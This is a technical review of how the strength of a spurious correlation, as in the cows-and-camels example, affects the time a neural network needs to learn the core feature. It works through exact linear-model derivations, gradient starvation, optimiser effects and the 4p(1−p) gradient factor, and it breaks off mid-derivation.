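# How the strength of a spurious correlation affects the time needed to learn the core feature

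## What is being measured

A neural network that learns to classify images from labelled examples often picks up patterns that accompany the right answer without determining it. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) gives the standard example, a thought experiment about a classifier trained on photographs of cows and camels. Most of the cows stand in green pasture and most of the camels in desert, so the network learns to label green landscapes "cow" and beige landscapes "camel". It does well on the training photographs but badly on photographs of cows on sand.

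Suppose the collection holds 10,000 photographs, half of cows and half of camels, and the animal stands on the wrong ground in 1,000 of them. Judging by the ground gives the wrong answer only for those 1,000 exceptions. The correlation between ground and animal gets stronger as the exceptions fall from 10 percent to 1 percent and then to 0.1 percent, which leaves 100 of them and then 10. Experiments show that a stronger correlation makes the network take longer to learn the animal's shape. It is harder to settle how steeply the delay grows and whether it has an upper limit, and the answer depends a good deal on what one chooses to time.

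### Terms and notation

The animal's shape is the core feature because it determines the label in every environment. The ground is a spurious cue, a feature that agrees with the label on most training examples but does not determine it. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the two by their distributions within a class: the core feature's distribution is the same in training and test data, while the cue's differs. Some authors call the core feature the "invariant" or "signal" feature.

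It matters that the core feature fully determines the label, because a classifier's reliance on the spurious feature then cannot be explained by information missing from the core feature. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) restricted themselves to such tasks for this reason in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*. A cow's shape, for example, already determines the label, so the ground behind it adds no information. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) uses a different definition, in which a spurious feature carries information about the target that the core feature lacks, but only during training. Relying on such a feature is sensible given the training data.

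The agreement p is the fraction of training examples on which the cue points to the correct label. With two balanced classes, p = 0.5 means no correlation and p = 1 means a perfect one. Majority examples are those on which the cue agrees with the label, and minority examples are those on which it contradicts the label, so the minority share is ε = 1 − p. A training set of n examples contains k distinct minority examples, where k is about εn. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) gives counts of k = 240 and n = 4,795 for Waterbirds, a standard benchmark of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, so ε is about 5 percent.

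The share p can change while the count k stays fixed. Nagarajan and colleagues started with equal numbers of majority and minority images, then duplicated the majority images until they outnumbered the minority ten to one. This raised p from 0.5 to about 0.91 without adding or removing any minority images. Networks trained on the enlarged set relied more on the cue, so p has an effect of its own.

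The literature has no agreed symbols, and a reader who confuses two of the meanings of λ can get a result backwards. In Qiu, Kuang and Goel's *Complexity Matters* (2024), λ is the agreement. In LaBonte and Muthukumar's *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026), λ is the minority share, although they describe it as the strength of the correlation, with lower values meaning stronger. Fazla and Hashemi's *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) uses α for the agreement and λ for the weight of each training example in the loss.

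| Work | Its measure | Equals | Value at 10 percent exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qiu and colleagues | λ | p | 0.9 |
| LaBonte and Muthukumar | λ | ε | 0.1 |
| Nagarajan and colleagues | p | p | 0.9 |
| Fazla and Hashemi | α | p | 0.9 |
| Barsbey and colleagues | ρ | ε | 0.1 |
| Kirichenko and colleagues | a percentage | p | 90% |

### How an example pushes on the weights

Let the network output a number f(x), positive for "cow" and negative for "camel", and let the label y be +1 or −1 to match. The margin of an example is m = y·f(x). A positive margin means a correct prediction, and a larger one means a more confident prediction. The usual training objective is the logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−m)), averaged over the examples. Gradient descent lowers it by repeating one small update of the weights w:

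w ← w + η · average of [ r · y · ∇f(x) ], with r = 1/(1 + e^m)

Here η is the learning rate, and ∇f(x) is the direction to move the weights to raise the output on that example. The residual r is the part of the label that the model has not yet fitted, and it scales the example's effect on the weights.

Before training, every margin is near 0 and every residual near 0.5. Suppose the network then learns only the ground, and outputs +4 for grass and −4 for sand. A typical photograph now has margin 4 and residual 0.018. An exception has margin −4 and residual 0.982, so it contributes about 55 times as much gradient. The shape indicates the correct label on every photograph, so they all contribute gradient towards using it. But the typical ones now contribute very little, and at ε = 0.1 percent there are very few exceptions to make up for them. Once a network classifies an example correctly using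 one feature, that example supplies little gradient for learning any other. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this effect "gradient starvation", and *Gradient Starvation* (2020) develops a theory of it.

A residual shrinks but never reaches zero, so measuring how long learning takes requires choosing a cutoff. In *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved that when a linear classifier is trained on data that a linear boundary can separate perfectly, its weights keep growing forever, in proportion to the logarithm of the number of steps t. The direction of the weights, which determines the predictions, approaches its final value only at a rate of about 1/log t.

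### Three meanings of "learned"

One finish line is that the core feature has become decodable. A researcher freezes the network, fits a new linear classifier to its last hidden layer on data where the cue is useless, and checks whether that classifier can read off the shape. This can succeed while the network's own output goes entirely by the ground. Kirichenko and colleagues showed as much with "Dominoes" images, which have a handwritten 0 or 1 on top as the cue and a harder picture below as the core feature. At p = 1, with no exceptions in the training data at all, the networks scored 0 percent on the worst of the four combinations of cue and label. Yet in two of the three versions of the task, a refitted classifier recovered the core feature with high accuracy. (The version with photographs of cars and trucks below was the hard one.)

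The result on Waterbirds at p = 1 was similar. Worst-group accuracy was 38.4 percent on ordinary test images and 94 percent on images with the background replaced by plain grey. This is weaker evidence about learning time because the network had already trained on ImageNet, a large, general photograph collection, and may have learned most of the bird features it needed before training on Waterbirds began.

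A stricter criterion requires the network to follow the core feature when it conflicts with the cue. Conflict accuracy measures this as the accuracy on examples where the two point to different labels. A network that follows only the cue scores 0. Qiu and colleagues use a similar measure called core correlation. On data with equal numbers of majority and minority examples, they average the product of the core feature's value and the sign of the network's output, both ±1. They record the time taken to reach 0.95, which corresponds to 97.5 percent accuracy on the balanced data, or 95 percent conflict accuracy if the network gets every majority example right.

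The strictest criterion is that the output hardly depends on the cue. In the ideal case, which Nagarajan and colleagues state formally, changing the ground under any animal would leave the output unchanged. A classifier can have high conflict accuracy without meeting this criterion. For example, a classifier's output could be 5 times the shape plus 3 times the ground, each coded ±1. It would classify every exception correctly, but with a margin of 2, compared with 8 for typical photographs, because its output still depends heavily on the ground.

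The gap between these last two criteria can be very large. Nagarajan and colleagues proved that, for linear classifiers on suitably simple data, the cue's contribution to the output relative to the core feature's shrinks only in proportion to 1/ln t, and more slowly for larger p. At this rate, halving the cue's relative contribution requires squaring the training time, for example from a thousand steps to a million. In the small nonlinear networks of Qiu and colleagues, when agreement was high, the cue stayed decodable long after the core feature had become dominant, and the weights that carried the cue stayed large.

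The same training run can therefore show a short, long or practically endless delay depending on the criterion, so a reported delay means little unless the paper states which criterion it used. Conflict accuracy is the closest measure for the question about cows and camels, because it tests whether the network classifies a cow on sand as a cow.

### Steps, epochs and examples seen

A step is one update of the weights, usually computed from a small batch of examples. The number of examples seen is the number of steps times the batch size. An epoch is usually one pass through the training set. On a given dataset these units differ only by constant factors, but the factors vary between papers and sometimes within one. Qiu and colleagues count 10,000 examples as an epoch in their main synthetic experiments, or about 156 steps at their batch size of 64, but on Waterbirds they count 500 images,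 roughly a tenth of the dataset. Fazla and Hashemi use t for steps in some places and epochs in others. Theorists often prefer steps times learning rate, because halving the learning rate roughly doubles the number of steps, so the product stays about the same.

A ratio avoids most of this trouble. The delay factor is the time to learn the core feature with the cue present, divided by the time without the correlation (p = 0.5). The units cancel if both runs use the same batch size and learning rate.

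The difference between online training and training on a fixed dataset does not cancel. In online training, every batch is freshly sampled and no example repeats. Nakkiran, Neyshabur and Sedghi (2020) compared the two on ordinary image classification in *The Deep Bootstrap Framework*. They trained one network on 50,000 images for 100 epochs and an identical network on 5 million images once, for the same number of steps. The two had similar test error, and across 500 randomly chosen architectures the gap was often within 3 percentage points.

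That agreement is much less reassuring for rare exceptions, because the average test error would barely change if the network got all of them wrong. At ε = 0.1 percent, the 50,000 images would contain 50 exceptions, each shown 100 times, while the stream of 5 million would contain about 5,000 different ones. Nakkiran and colleagues also claim agreement only until the fixed-data run has nearly fitted its training set, which they put at 1 percent training error. A network that relies only on the ground already has an error of 0.1 percent, so it would pass that point without getting a single exception right. After that, the online run can keep improving, whereas the fixed-data run eventually stops changing, possibly because it has memorized its few exceptions one by one. With fixed data, the time to learn the core feature may therefore be infinite even when ε is well above zero.

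### What it would mean to diverge or to saturate

Let T(ε) be the time needed to meet the chosen criterion for learning the core feature. As the exceptions become rarer and ε goes to 0, the delay diverges if T(ε) grows without bound and saturates if T(ε) stays below some finite value.

T can diverge steeply or very gently as ε shrinks. If a network needs 1,000 steps at 10 percent exceptions and T grows in proportion to 1/ε, it needs 10,000 steps at 1 percent and 100,000 at 0.1 percent. This growth would be expected if learning the shape took a fixed number of encounters with exceptions, because a batch of 64 contains about six at ε = 10 percent, while at 0.1 percent one appears roughly every sixteen batches. If T instead grows like log(1/ε), the network needs 2,000 steps at 1 percent and 3,000 at 0.1 percent. If the delay saturates, it might need 1,800 and 1,900. Measurements at 10 and 1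 percent alone could not distinguish logarithmic growth from saturation.

Saturation in online training would mean that some fixed number of examples, N, is enough however small ε is. The chance that N fresh examples include no exception is (1 − ε)^N, which approaches 1 as ε goes to 0. The network would therefore have to learn the core feature within N examples from data in which shape and ground never disagree. The Dominoes networks at p = 1 did this in two versions out of three if "learned" means decodable, but they scored zero if it means that the core feature determines the output on conflict examples.

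In a fixed dataset, the smallest minority share above zero is 1/n, a single exception, so ε can approach 0 only if the dataset grows. It then matters whether k stays at ten photographs as n increases or also grows.

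## Exact results for linear models

For a linear classifier with two weights, the time needed to learn the core feature has an exact formula. Nagarajan and colleagues study such a classifier on a dataset that reduces the cow and camel problem to four points. The core feature is +1 for cows and −1 for camels, and the cue is +1 for grass and −1 for sand. The cue matches the label in a share p of the data (cows on grass and camels on sand) and differs from it in the remaining share ε (cows on sand and camels on grass).

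The classifier's output is f = w_c · core + w_s · cue. Any positive w_c with w_s = 0 classifies all four points correctly, so any delay in learning the core feature must come from how gradient descent reaches a solution.

### The 1/ε law

Both weights start at zero and follow gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Time t corresponds to the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate. We derived the solution below and checked it against the equations in the paper's appendix.

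On a majority example the cue agrees with the label, so the margin is M = w_c + w_s. On a minority example the cue points the other way, and the margin is m = w_c − w_s. The average logistic loss is

L = p · log(1 + e^(−M)) + ε · log(1 + e^(−m))

Gradient flow moves each weight down the slope of L:

dw_c/dt = p/(1 + e^M) + ε/(1 + e^m)

dw_s/dt = p/(1 + e^M) − ε/(1 + e^m)

Adding these two equations gives the speed of M, and subtracting them gives the speed of m:

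dM/dt = 2p/(1 + e^M)

dm/dt = 2ε/(1 + e^m)

Each margin's equation is now independent of the other margin. A majority example raises both weights by the same amount, so it does not change the minority margin, m = w_c − w_s. Only minority examples change m, at a rate proportional to their share of the training data.

Rearranging the last equation gives (1 + e^m) dm = 2ε dt. Integrating from m = 0 at t = 0 then gives

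t = (m + e^m − 1)/(2ε)

At m = 1, the classifier assigns the correct label a probability of 73 percent on the exceptions. It reaches this point at t = e/(2ε), or about 1.36/ε. This gives t = 2.7 for balanced data (ε = 0.5), 14 for ε = 0.1, 136 for ε = 0.01 and 1,359 for ε = 0.001. At a learning rate of 0.1, training to t = 1,359 takes 13,590 steps.

The delay factor is exactly 1/(2ε) for any target value of m, because ε only rescales training time. This also confirms the guess that learning takes a fixed number of exceptions. With batches of 64 fresh examples and a learning rate of 0.1, the classifier reaches m = 1 after about 870 exceptions, whether they make up a tenth of the data or a thousandth.

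The appendix of Nagarajan and colleagues contains the same equation for the minority margin, written as m + e^m = 2(1 − p)t + 1. They also solve the problem for the exponential loss, e^(−margin), which theorists often use because it behaves like the logistic loss at large margins and is easier to handle. The solution there is m = ln(1 + 2εt), which reaches 1 at about 0.86/ε. The constant differs but the law is the same. (Readers who consult the appendix should know that the upper bound in its theorem on logistic loss has the fraction (1 − p)/p upside down, which makes the bound negative. The exact equations do not have this problem.)

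This model is a poor guide to conflict accuracy because its classifier gets every exception right as soon as training starts, for any ε above zero. Since dm/dt is positive from the start, m is above zero at every t > 0. At ε = 0.001 and t = 10 the margin is only about 0.01, so the classifier gives the correct label a probability barely above one half. The core feature and the cue have exactly the same size, so the majority examples leave the exceptions on the decision boundary, and even a tiny contribution from the exceptions moves them to the correct side. Real cues rarely match the core feature so evenly.

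### A stronger or weaker cue

Suppose the cue takes the values +B and −B, while the core feature stays at ±1. A larger input raises the output more for a given weight, and it also makes that weight grow faster, so the effect goes as B². With r_M = 1/(1 + e^M) and r_m = 1/(1 + e^m) for the residuals of the two groups, the same steps as before give

dM/dt = (1 + B²) · p · r_M − (B² − 1) · ε · r_m

dm/dt = (1 + B²) · ε · r_m − (B² − 1) · p · r_M

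For B above 1, the majority examples push the minority margin m down. At t = 0 both residuals are ½, and the speed of m is ½ · [1 − B²(2p − 1)]. For B = 2 this is negative whenever p exceeds 0.625, so even a modest correlation makes the classifier get worse on the minority examples before it gets better. Fazla and Hashemi find a similar pattern in a more general model of initial speeds and accelerations, where the majority margin initially rises and always decelerates, while the minority margin accelerates if the cue is strong enough. *Bias in Motion* (2024) solves a different linear model, trained by stochastic gradient descent, and also finds that the classifier aligns almost perfectly with the spurious direction at intermediate times and only later with the true one.

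At first the exceptions are too rare to matter, and m falls as M rises, following m = −κM, where κ = (B² − 1)/(B² + 1), or 0.6 for B = 2. As M grows, the majority residual shrinks like e^(−M), while the exceptions, now badly misclassified, have residuals close to 1. The two pushes balance once e^(−M) has fallen to about ε. M is then about log(1/ε), and m reaches its lowest point, about −κ · log(1/ε), up to a constant.

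From then on M hardly changes, and m climbs at a speed of about 4B²ε/(1 + B²), slowing somewhat as it nears zero. (For very large B, the push on the core weight has by then dropped to 4p(1 − p) of its initial value, a factor that Qiu and colleagues derive for neural networks.) The classifier has to climb a distance of order log(1/ε) at a speed of order ε. For small ε the crossing time is therefore

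T ≈ (B² − 1)/(4B²) · (1/ε) · log(1/ε)

plus a smaller term of order 1/ε. For B = 2, numerical solution of the two equations puts the bottom of the dip at about −2.0 for ε = 0.01 and −3.4 for ε = 0.001. The exceptions cross to the correct side at about t = 9 for ε = 0.1, 140 for ε = 0.01, 1,800 for ε = 0.001 and 22,500 for ε = 0.0001. Each tenfold drop in ε multiplies the time by somewhere between 12 and 16, compared with exactly 10 when the cue and core are equal.

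How much stronger the cue is makes surprisingly little difference. The coefficient (B² − 1)/(4B²) is 0.19 at B = 2 and never exceeds 0.25. The model learns a very strong cue very quickly, but the cue's weight stops growing once the gradient from the exceptions balances the gradient from the majority. The core feature's contribution then has to exceed the cue's, which depends on ε and hardly at all on B.

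The extra logarithm comes from the logistic loss, whose residual cannot exceed 1. An exception at margin −10 therefore contributes hardly more to the gradient than one at margin −3. Under the exponential loss, the contribution keeps growing as the prediction gets worse, and the same calculation gives a crossing time of about 1/(2ε) for small ε and any B above 1.

When the cue is weaker (B below 1), the factor (B² − 1) is negative, so the majority examples also raise the minority margin and the minority examples are no longer necessary. With B = 0.5 and p = 1, m equals 0.6 · M and reaches 1 at t = 4.8, compared with 2.7 on balanced data. As ε shrinks to zero, the delay factor levels off at about 1.8. Whether the delay levels off or diverges therefore depends on which feature has the larger scale, even in this simple model.

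### The case p = 1

If the training data contain no exceptions, the core feature and the cue point the same way in every example, and under gradient flow their weights grow in the fixed ratio 1 : B. At B = 1 the output on any conflict example is exactly zero, so the classifier favors neither class for a cow on sand. At B = 2 the margin on such an example is −0.6 · M. Since M grows like log t, the classifier becomes ever more confident in the wrong answer, and the crossing never occurs.

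Yet the core weight grows without limit at p = 1. At B = 2 it supplies a fifth of the output on typical photographs. By any measure based on the weight alone, the classifier has learned to use the core feature, but its conflict accuracy is zero.

In the limit of infinite training, the change from p = 1 to p slightly below 1 is abrupt. Soudry and colleagues proved that gradient descent on linearly separable data approaches the direction of the maximum-margin classifier, the one with the smallest weights that give every training example a margin of at least 1. This classifier depends on which points occur in the data but not on how often they occur. If all four points are present, it has w_s = 0, whether the exceptions make up half of the data or a billionth. Without the exceptions, it relies on the cue in the proportion 1 : B. There is no such jump at any finite time, because a run with very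 small ε follows the p = 1 run closely until t is of order 1/ε and only then departs from it.

### How slowly the cue's share declines

Soudry and colleagues also give the form of the weights at late times:

w(t) = ŵ · log t + ρ(t)

Here ŵ is the maximum-margin vector and ρ(t) is a remainder that stays bounded for almost every dataset. The loss falls as 1/t, but the remainder becomes negligible only as log t grows.

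In the four-point model with B = 1, one can read off the remainder from the exact solution. For large t, M is close to ln(2pt) and m is close to ln(2εt), so

w_c ≈ ln t + ½ ln(4pε)

w_s ≈ ½ ln(p/ε)

The cue's weight therefore climbs to a plateau of 1.1 for ε = 0.1, 2.3 for ε = 0.01 and 3.45 for ε = 0.001. Gradient descent never unlearns the cue, and the cue's share of the output shrinks only because the core weight keeps growing. At ε = 0.001, the exceptions reach a margin of 1 when w_c is about 4.45 and w_s about 3.45. The classifier then gets every exception right, but 44 percent of its output on typical photographs still comes from the ground.

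Nagarajan and colleagues saw this in a run on 2,048 points drawn from the four-point distribution. The cue's share of the total weight seemed to get stuck, at a higher level for larger p, although in theory it must go to zero. They call the cause "statistical skew". Majority examples outnumber minority ones, so the early updates put weight on the cue, and later gradients are too small to remove it quickly. They distinguish this from "geometric skew", the subject of their Theorem 1, which arises when the minority examples are easier to fit than the whole dataset. Duplicating majority images, as in their experiment with enlarged image sets, produces only statistical skew.

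Their Theorem 2 puts bounds on the effect for a whole class of tasks. The core feature may have many dimensions, provided that it fully determines the label, that the cue takes two values, and that the cue is independent of the core feature within each class. In the absence of geometric skew, gradient flow on the exponential loss gives, at large t,

Ω( ln[(1 + p)/(1 + √(p(1 − p)))] / ln t ) ≤ cue's contribution / core's contribution ≤ O( ln[p/(1 − p)] / ln t )

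Ω and O mean that the bounds hold up to constant factors. At p = 0.5 both bounds are zero, as they should be. As p approaches 1, the upper bound grows without limit, while the numerator of the lower bound tends to ln 2. (The full version of the theorem has a constant in place of the 1s, and for the four-point data the limit becomes ln 1.5.) So the theorem doesn't settle whether a stronger correlation increases the cue's influence indefinitely or only up to a point.

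For B = 1, the exact solution shows that the ratio of cue to core levels off at 1 as ε goes to zero at a fixed time t, because the minority margin m stays near zero and w_c and w_s are almost equal. For a cue of size B, the ratio levels off at B². The upper bound diverges in this limit, so it is correct but uninformative. In the version of the theorem for the four-point data, the bound is ln(p/(1 − p))/ln(1 + 2t), which exceeds 1 until t is about 1/(2ε). It therefore becomes informative only after the exceptions have begun to affect learning.

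Now fix a target ratio R below 1 and ask how long the classifier takes to reach it. The ratio of w_s to w_c is (M − m)/(M + m). Inserting M ≈ ln(2t) and m ≈ ln(2εt) gives

R ≈ ln(1/ε) / [2 ln(2t) − ln(1/ε)]

and solving for t gives

t ≈ ½ · ε^(−(1+R)/(2R))

For R = 0.5, where the cue contributes half as much as the core, the time grows as ε^(−1.5). For R = 0.1, it grows as ε^(−5.5). Both limits are consistent with Theorem 2, in that reliance on the cue saturates at a fixed time, while the time needed to remove it diverges, and diverges faster the more complete the removal must be.

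The table gives times for the four criteria. An entry of 0 means that the classifier meets the criterion from the start.

| ε | Minority margin reaches 1 (B = 1) | Exceptions on the correct side (B = 2) | Cue-to-core ratio falls to 0.5 (B = 1) | Cue-to-core ratio falls to 0.1 (B = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 14 | 9 | 15 | 98,000 |
| 0.01 | 136 | 140 | 600 | 4.8 × 10^10 |
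| 0.001 | 1,359 | 1,800 | 17,700 | 1.6 × 10^16 |

The experiment in the bottom right corner is impractical to run. Two researchers could train the same model on the same data and correctly report that the delay grows as 1/ε or as 1/ε^5.5, depending on what they measured.

### Other datasets and other optimisers

The 1/ε law from the four-point data also holds, as an upper limit, in richer linear problems. Shamir (2020), in *Gradient Methods Never Overfit On Separable Data*, points out that a classifier can get every example right long before its direction is close to the maximum-margin one, so the 1/log t rate alone is a poor guide to accuracy. He proves that, under gradient flow on the exponential loss, the average loss after time T is at most 1/(γ²T), where γ is the smallest margin achieved by the best classifier with weights of length 1.

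A misclassified example has an exponential loss of at least 1, so if the classifier gets all the exceptions wrong, the average loss is at least ε. Once T exceeds 1/(γ²ε), the average loss is below ε, so the classifier gets at least one exception right. For any linearly separable dataset, the time needed to get at least one exception right therefore grows no faster than 1/ε for fixed γ. Shamir also shows that his guarantees on how many examples reach a good margin are essentially the best possible.

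Plain gradient descent is this slow on some datasets. In *Tight Bounds for Logistic Regression with Large Stepsize Gradient Descent*, Crawshaw and Liu (2026) construct one on which it needs on the order of n/γ steps to classify all n training examples correctly, however large the constant step size. If one of the n examples is an exception, ε = 1/n, so a time proportional to n follows the 1/ε law.

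But the law comes from plain gradient descent, not from the data. *Minimax Optimal Convergence of Gradient Descent in Logistic Regression* (2025) shows that gradient descent with large step sizes that adapt during training reaches an arbitrarily small loss within about 1/γ² steps. This bound does not depend on the number of examples or the share of exceptions. The loss may rise during training, and the paper proves that no adaptive schedule can be this fast if the loss has to fall at every step. Step sizes also affect the slow decline of the cue. *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Nacson, Lee and Gunasekar, 2018) confirms that 1/log t is the best rate for a fixed step size. For the exponential loss, it improves the rate to log(t)/√t with aggressive steps that make up for the vanishing gradients.

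Adam rescales the gradient of each weight separately. Sign descent, a common simplification of Adam, uses only the sign of each weight's gradient, so all weights move at the same speed. *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models* (2024) compares sign descent with gradient flow on a simple problem with rare and common classes. How fast the model learns a class depends strongly on the class's frequency under gradient flow, but not at all under sign descent.

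Rare exceptions to a cue differ somewhat from a rare class because they share their weights with the majority. In the four-point model with B = 1, sign descent increases w_c and w_s together until the two groups' gradients on w_s cancel, then holds w_s near that value while w_c keeps growing. By this calculation, the minority margin reaches 1 at t = 1 on balanced data and at t = 4.6 for ε = 0.001. The delay factor is 4.6, compared with 500 for gradient flow, and it grows only like ½ log(1/ε). This assumes exact gradients. At ε = 0.001, fifteen out of sixteen batches of 64 would contain no exception, and the cue's gradient would always be positive in those batches, so the benefit of sign descent could be much smaller in practice.

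### What these models leave out

The two-weight model cannot memorize individual examples. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, add 298 coordinates of random noise to a core feature of size 1 and a cue of size B = 10. They train a linear classifier on 1,000 examples with p = 0.9, then test it on data where the correlation is reversed. After 50,000 epochs, the classifier gets every training example right, but its test accuracy is still below 50 percent. The two-weight model with the same B and ε classifies the exceptions correctly by about t = 10.

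The classifier fits the roughly 100 exceptions in the training set by using each one's random noise pattern instead of giving more weight to the core feature. It is right on only about 30 percent of new exceptions, because their noise patterns differ. More training cannot fix this, because with a strong enough cue and enough noise dimensions, the maximum-margin classifier itself depends more on the cue than on the core feature. The laws above therefore describe a classifier that either sees unlimited fresh data or has no spare dimensions in which to fit noise.

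A more basic limitation is that a linear model receives the core feature as an input. The feature is decodable before training begins, so the model cannot show how long a network takes to make it decodable. Both terms in the equation for dw_c/dt are also positive, so the cue can slow the growth of the core weight but never stop or reverse it. A neural network has to construct a feature such as "the shape of a cow" from pixels, and competition from the cue may interfere with this. In the nonlinear task of LaBonte and Muthukumar, a stronger cue component actively inhibits the growth of the core feature inside the network, an effect absent from the two-weight equations.

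Nonlinearity can also create a preference between features that predict the label equally well. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) compares features that differ in availability, meaning how easily a network can extract them. In its theoretical analysis, linear networks show no bias towards the more available feature, but networks with ReLU units do. These standard nonlinear units pass positive inputs and block negative ones. A linear model can thus explain why rare exceptions slow learning, but the relative strength of cue and core, which determined whether learning time saturated or diverged, has to be assumed.

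## How a learned cue shrinks the gradient for the core feature

A neural network that has to construct both the cue and the core feature usually finishes the cue first. Qiu and colleagues calculate that the gradient for the core feature then shrinks to 4p(1 − p) of what it would be without the correlation, which is 36 percent at p = 0.9 and 0.4 percent at p = 0.999.

The inputs are strings of bits, each +1 or −1. The parity of a group of bits is their product, and the number of bits in the group is its degree. Parities are hard for gradient descent because knowing all but one of the bits gives no information about the product. The core feature is the parity of c bits, and it equals the label. The cue is the parity of s other bits, with s smaller than c, and any remaining bits are noise. The two parities agree on a fraction p of the examples.

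### The factor 4p(1 − p)

Suppose that part of the network computes the cue and multiplies it by a number a, while the rest still outputs almost nothing. The average logistic loss is then

L = p · log(1 + e^(−a)) + (1 − p) · log(1 + e^a)

It is lowest at

a = log(p/(1 − p))

This is Lemma 2 of the paper. With this output, the network assigns probability p to the label the cue indicates, and no classifier that uses only the cue can do better. Majority examples now have margin a and residual 1 − p, while minority examples have margin −a and residual p.

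The core bits have the same distribution in both groups, so the average push per example towards the core feature has the same direction in both and scales with the residual. (Neurons that also respond to the cue bits get an extra push from each group, but the two extras cancel.) The total is

p · (1 − p) from the majority + (1 − p) · p from the minority = 2p(1 − p)

Without the correlation, a is 0, every residual is ½ and the total is ½. Dividing the total with the correlation by this total gives 4p(1 − p), the factor in Lemma 3. In the lemma's wording, the gradient is "smaller" by this factor, but the proof shows that the factor multiplies the gradient.

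If the core part needs a fixed amount of push before it produces a useful output, its learning time grows by the inverse of the factor:

| p | Majority residual | Minority residual | Core gradient relative to p = 0.5 | Implied delay factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.64 | 1.6 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.36 | 2.8 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.19 | 5.3 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.040 | 25 |
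| 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.0040 | 250 |

For small ε, the delay factor is about 1/(4ε). It scales as 1/ε, as in the linear model, but the constant is half what it was when the cue and core feature were equally strong.

Each group supplies exactly half of the core gradient, however rare the minority is. At p = 0.999, a thousand examples contain one exception with residual 0.999 and 999 typical examples with residual 0.001 each, so the exception contributes as much as all the others together. The shares are equal because, as in the linear model, the cue stops growing when the two groups' gradient contributions to it are equal and opposite. Their contributions to the core part have the same equal sizes but point in the same direction, so they add.

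The exceptions therefore supply half of the remaining gradient and preserve the other half, which comes from the typical examples. Without the exceptions, the cue's output would keep growing and the residuals of the typical examples would fall towards zero.

A calculation made here suggests that raising the learning rate can cancel the factor only up to a point. The average squared residual is p(1 − p), compared with ¼ when there is no correlation, so the random variation between batches is multiplied by the square root of 4p(1 − p), while the useful signal is multiplied by 4p(1 − p) and so shrinks more. To keep the same ratio of signal to noise, a batch needs 1/(4p(1 − p)) times as many examples, which is the same factor by which the number of steps would otherwise grow. At p = 0.999, that is 250 times as many examples.

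### What the derivation assumes

The network has to consist of two separate parts, one for the cue and one for everything else, including the core feature. The first part has to be fully fitted, and the second has to output almost nothing. Qiu and colleagues do not prove that training reaches such a state, and they leave a full analysis to later work.

The paper gives a reason why the parts of the network that learn the cue and the core feature might stay separate. If a neuron's weight on each cue bit is larger than all its weights on the core bits combined, the core bits are too weak to switch it on or off. Lemma 4 shows that, under simplifying assumptions about what the network has already learned, the neuron's gradient on those core bits is then exactly zero. A neuron that has specialized in the cue therefore stays specialized in it, and other neurons have to learn the core feature. A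 small network might not have enough of them left. The paper acknowledges that proving a lasting separation seems hard.

Assuming that the cue is fully fitted can cause errors when ε is very small, because fitting then takes a long time. Under logistic loss, if the network receives a cue of size B as an input, the majority residual takes about 0.7/(B²ε) to come within a factor of two of its final value. This estimate was also calculated for this report. For B = 1 and ε = 0.001, it gives about 700 time units. Until then, the typical examples contribute a larger gradient to the core part than the values in the table reflect. If an easy core feature emerges during this period, the table overstates its delay.

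### Why the network learns the cue first

At the very start, every residual is ½, whatever p is. The two features still receive different gradients because one parity is harder to detect than the other. Lemma 1 compares the gradient on each kind of bit with the gradient on an irrelevant bit, for a suitable set of neurons in a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units. Up to sign, the differences are

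cue bit: (p − ½) · (ξ_{s−1} − ξ_{s+1})

core bit: ½ · (ξ_{c−1} − ξ_{c+1})

ξ_k measures how strongly a majority vote over all n bits correlates with the product of k of them. The majority vote appears in the formula because a ReLU neuron with weights of ±1 switches on when most of its inputs match its weights. The size of ξ_k is roughly n^(−(k−1)/2), so each extra bit in a parity weakens its signal by a factor of about √n. For long strings, the cue's advantage is therefore about (2p − 1) · n^((c−s)/2).

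The cue's exact advantage is smaller for short strings. For n = 21, a cue of degree 4 and a core feature of degree 10, the exact values of ξ_k give a cue gradient about 20 · (2p − 1) times the core gradient, or 16 times at p = 0.9. The cue has the larger gradient whenever p exceeds about 0.525, so a very weak correlation is enough for the network to start by learning the cue.

The gradient for the core bits does not contain p, so the correlation does not slow learning of the core feature at the start of training. The whole delay comes later, from the cue the network has learned by then.

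That explains why an easier cue does more damage. Suppose the core feature would take T₀ steps without the correlation, and the network finishes fitting the cue after τ steps, where τ is less than T₀. If the core feature grows at full speed until τ and at the reduced speed afterwards, it takes

T = τ + (T₀ − τ)/(4p(1 − p))

With T₀ = 1,000 and p = 0.99, a cue that the network learns almost immediately raises the time needed to learn the core feature to about 25,000 steps. A cue that takes 500 steps to learn raises it to about 13,100, and one that takes 900 steps raises it to about 3,400. The formula is this report's simplification, since the gradient falls gradually as the network learns the cue. It also implies that a cue as hard as the core feature causes no delay, but in the experiments of Qiu and colleagues, even cues of nearly the same difficulty noticeably slow the learning of the core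 feature.

The paper also proves that the network learns a cue of degree s from about n^O(s)/p examples if s is much smaller than c. This proof is for a simplified procedure that takes one step on the hidden layer and then trains only the output layer. The paper gives no matching guarantee for the core feature.

### Once the core feature begins to emerge

The factor 4p(1 − p) applies while the core part outputs nothing. Qiu and colleagues extend it to a core part that outputs g times the core feature, on the assumption that the cue part keeps adjusting to the best value a(g) for the current g. The core gradient relative to the case without correlation is then

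2p · (1 + e^g)/(1 + e^(g + a(g)))

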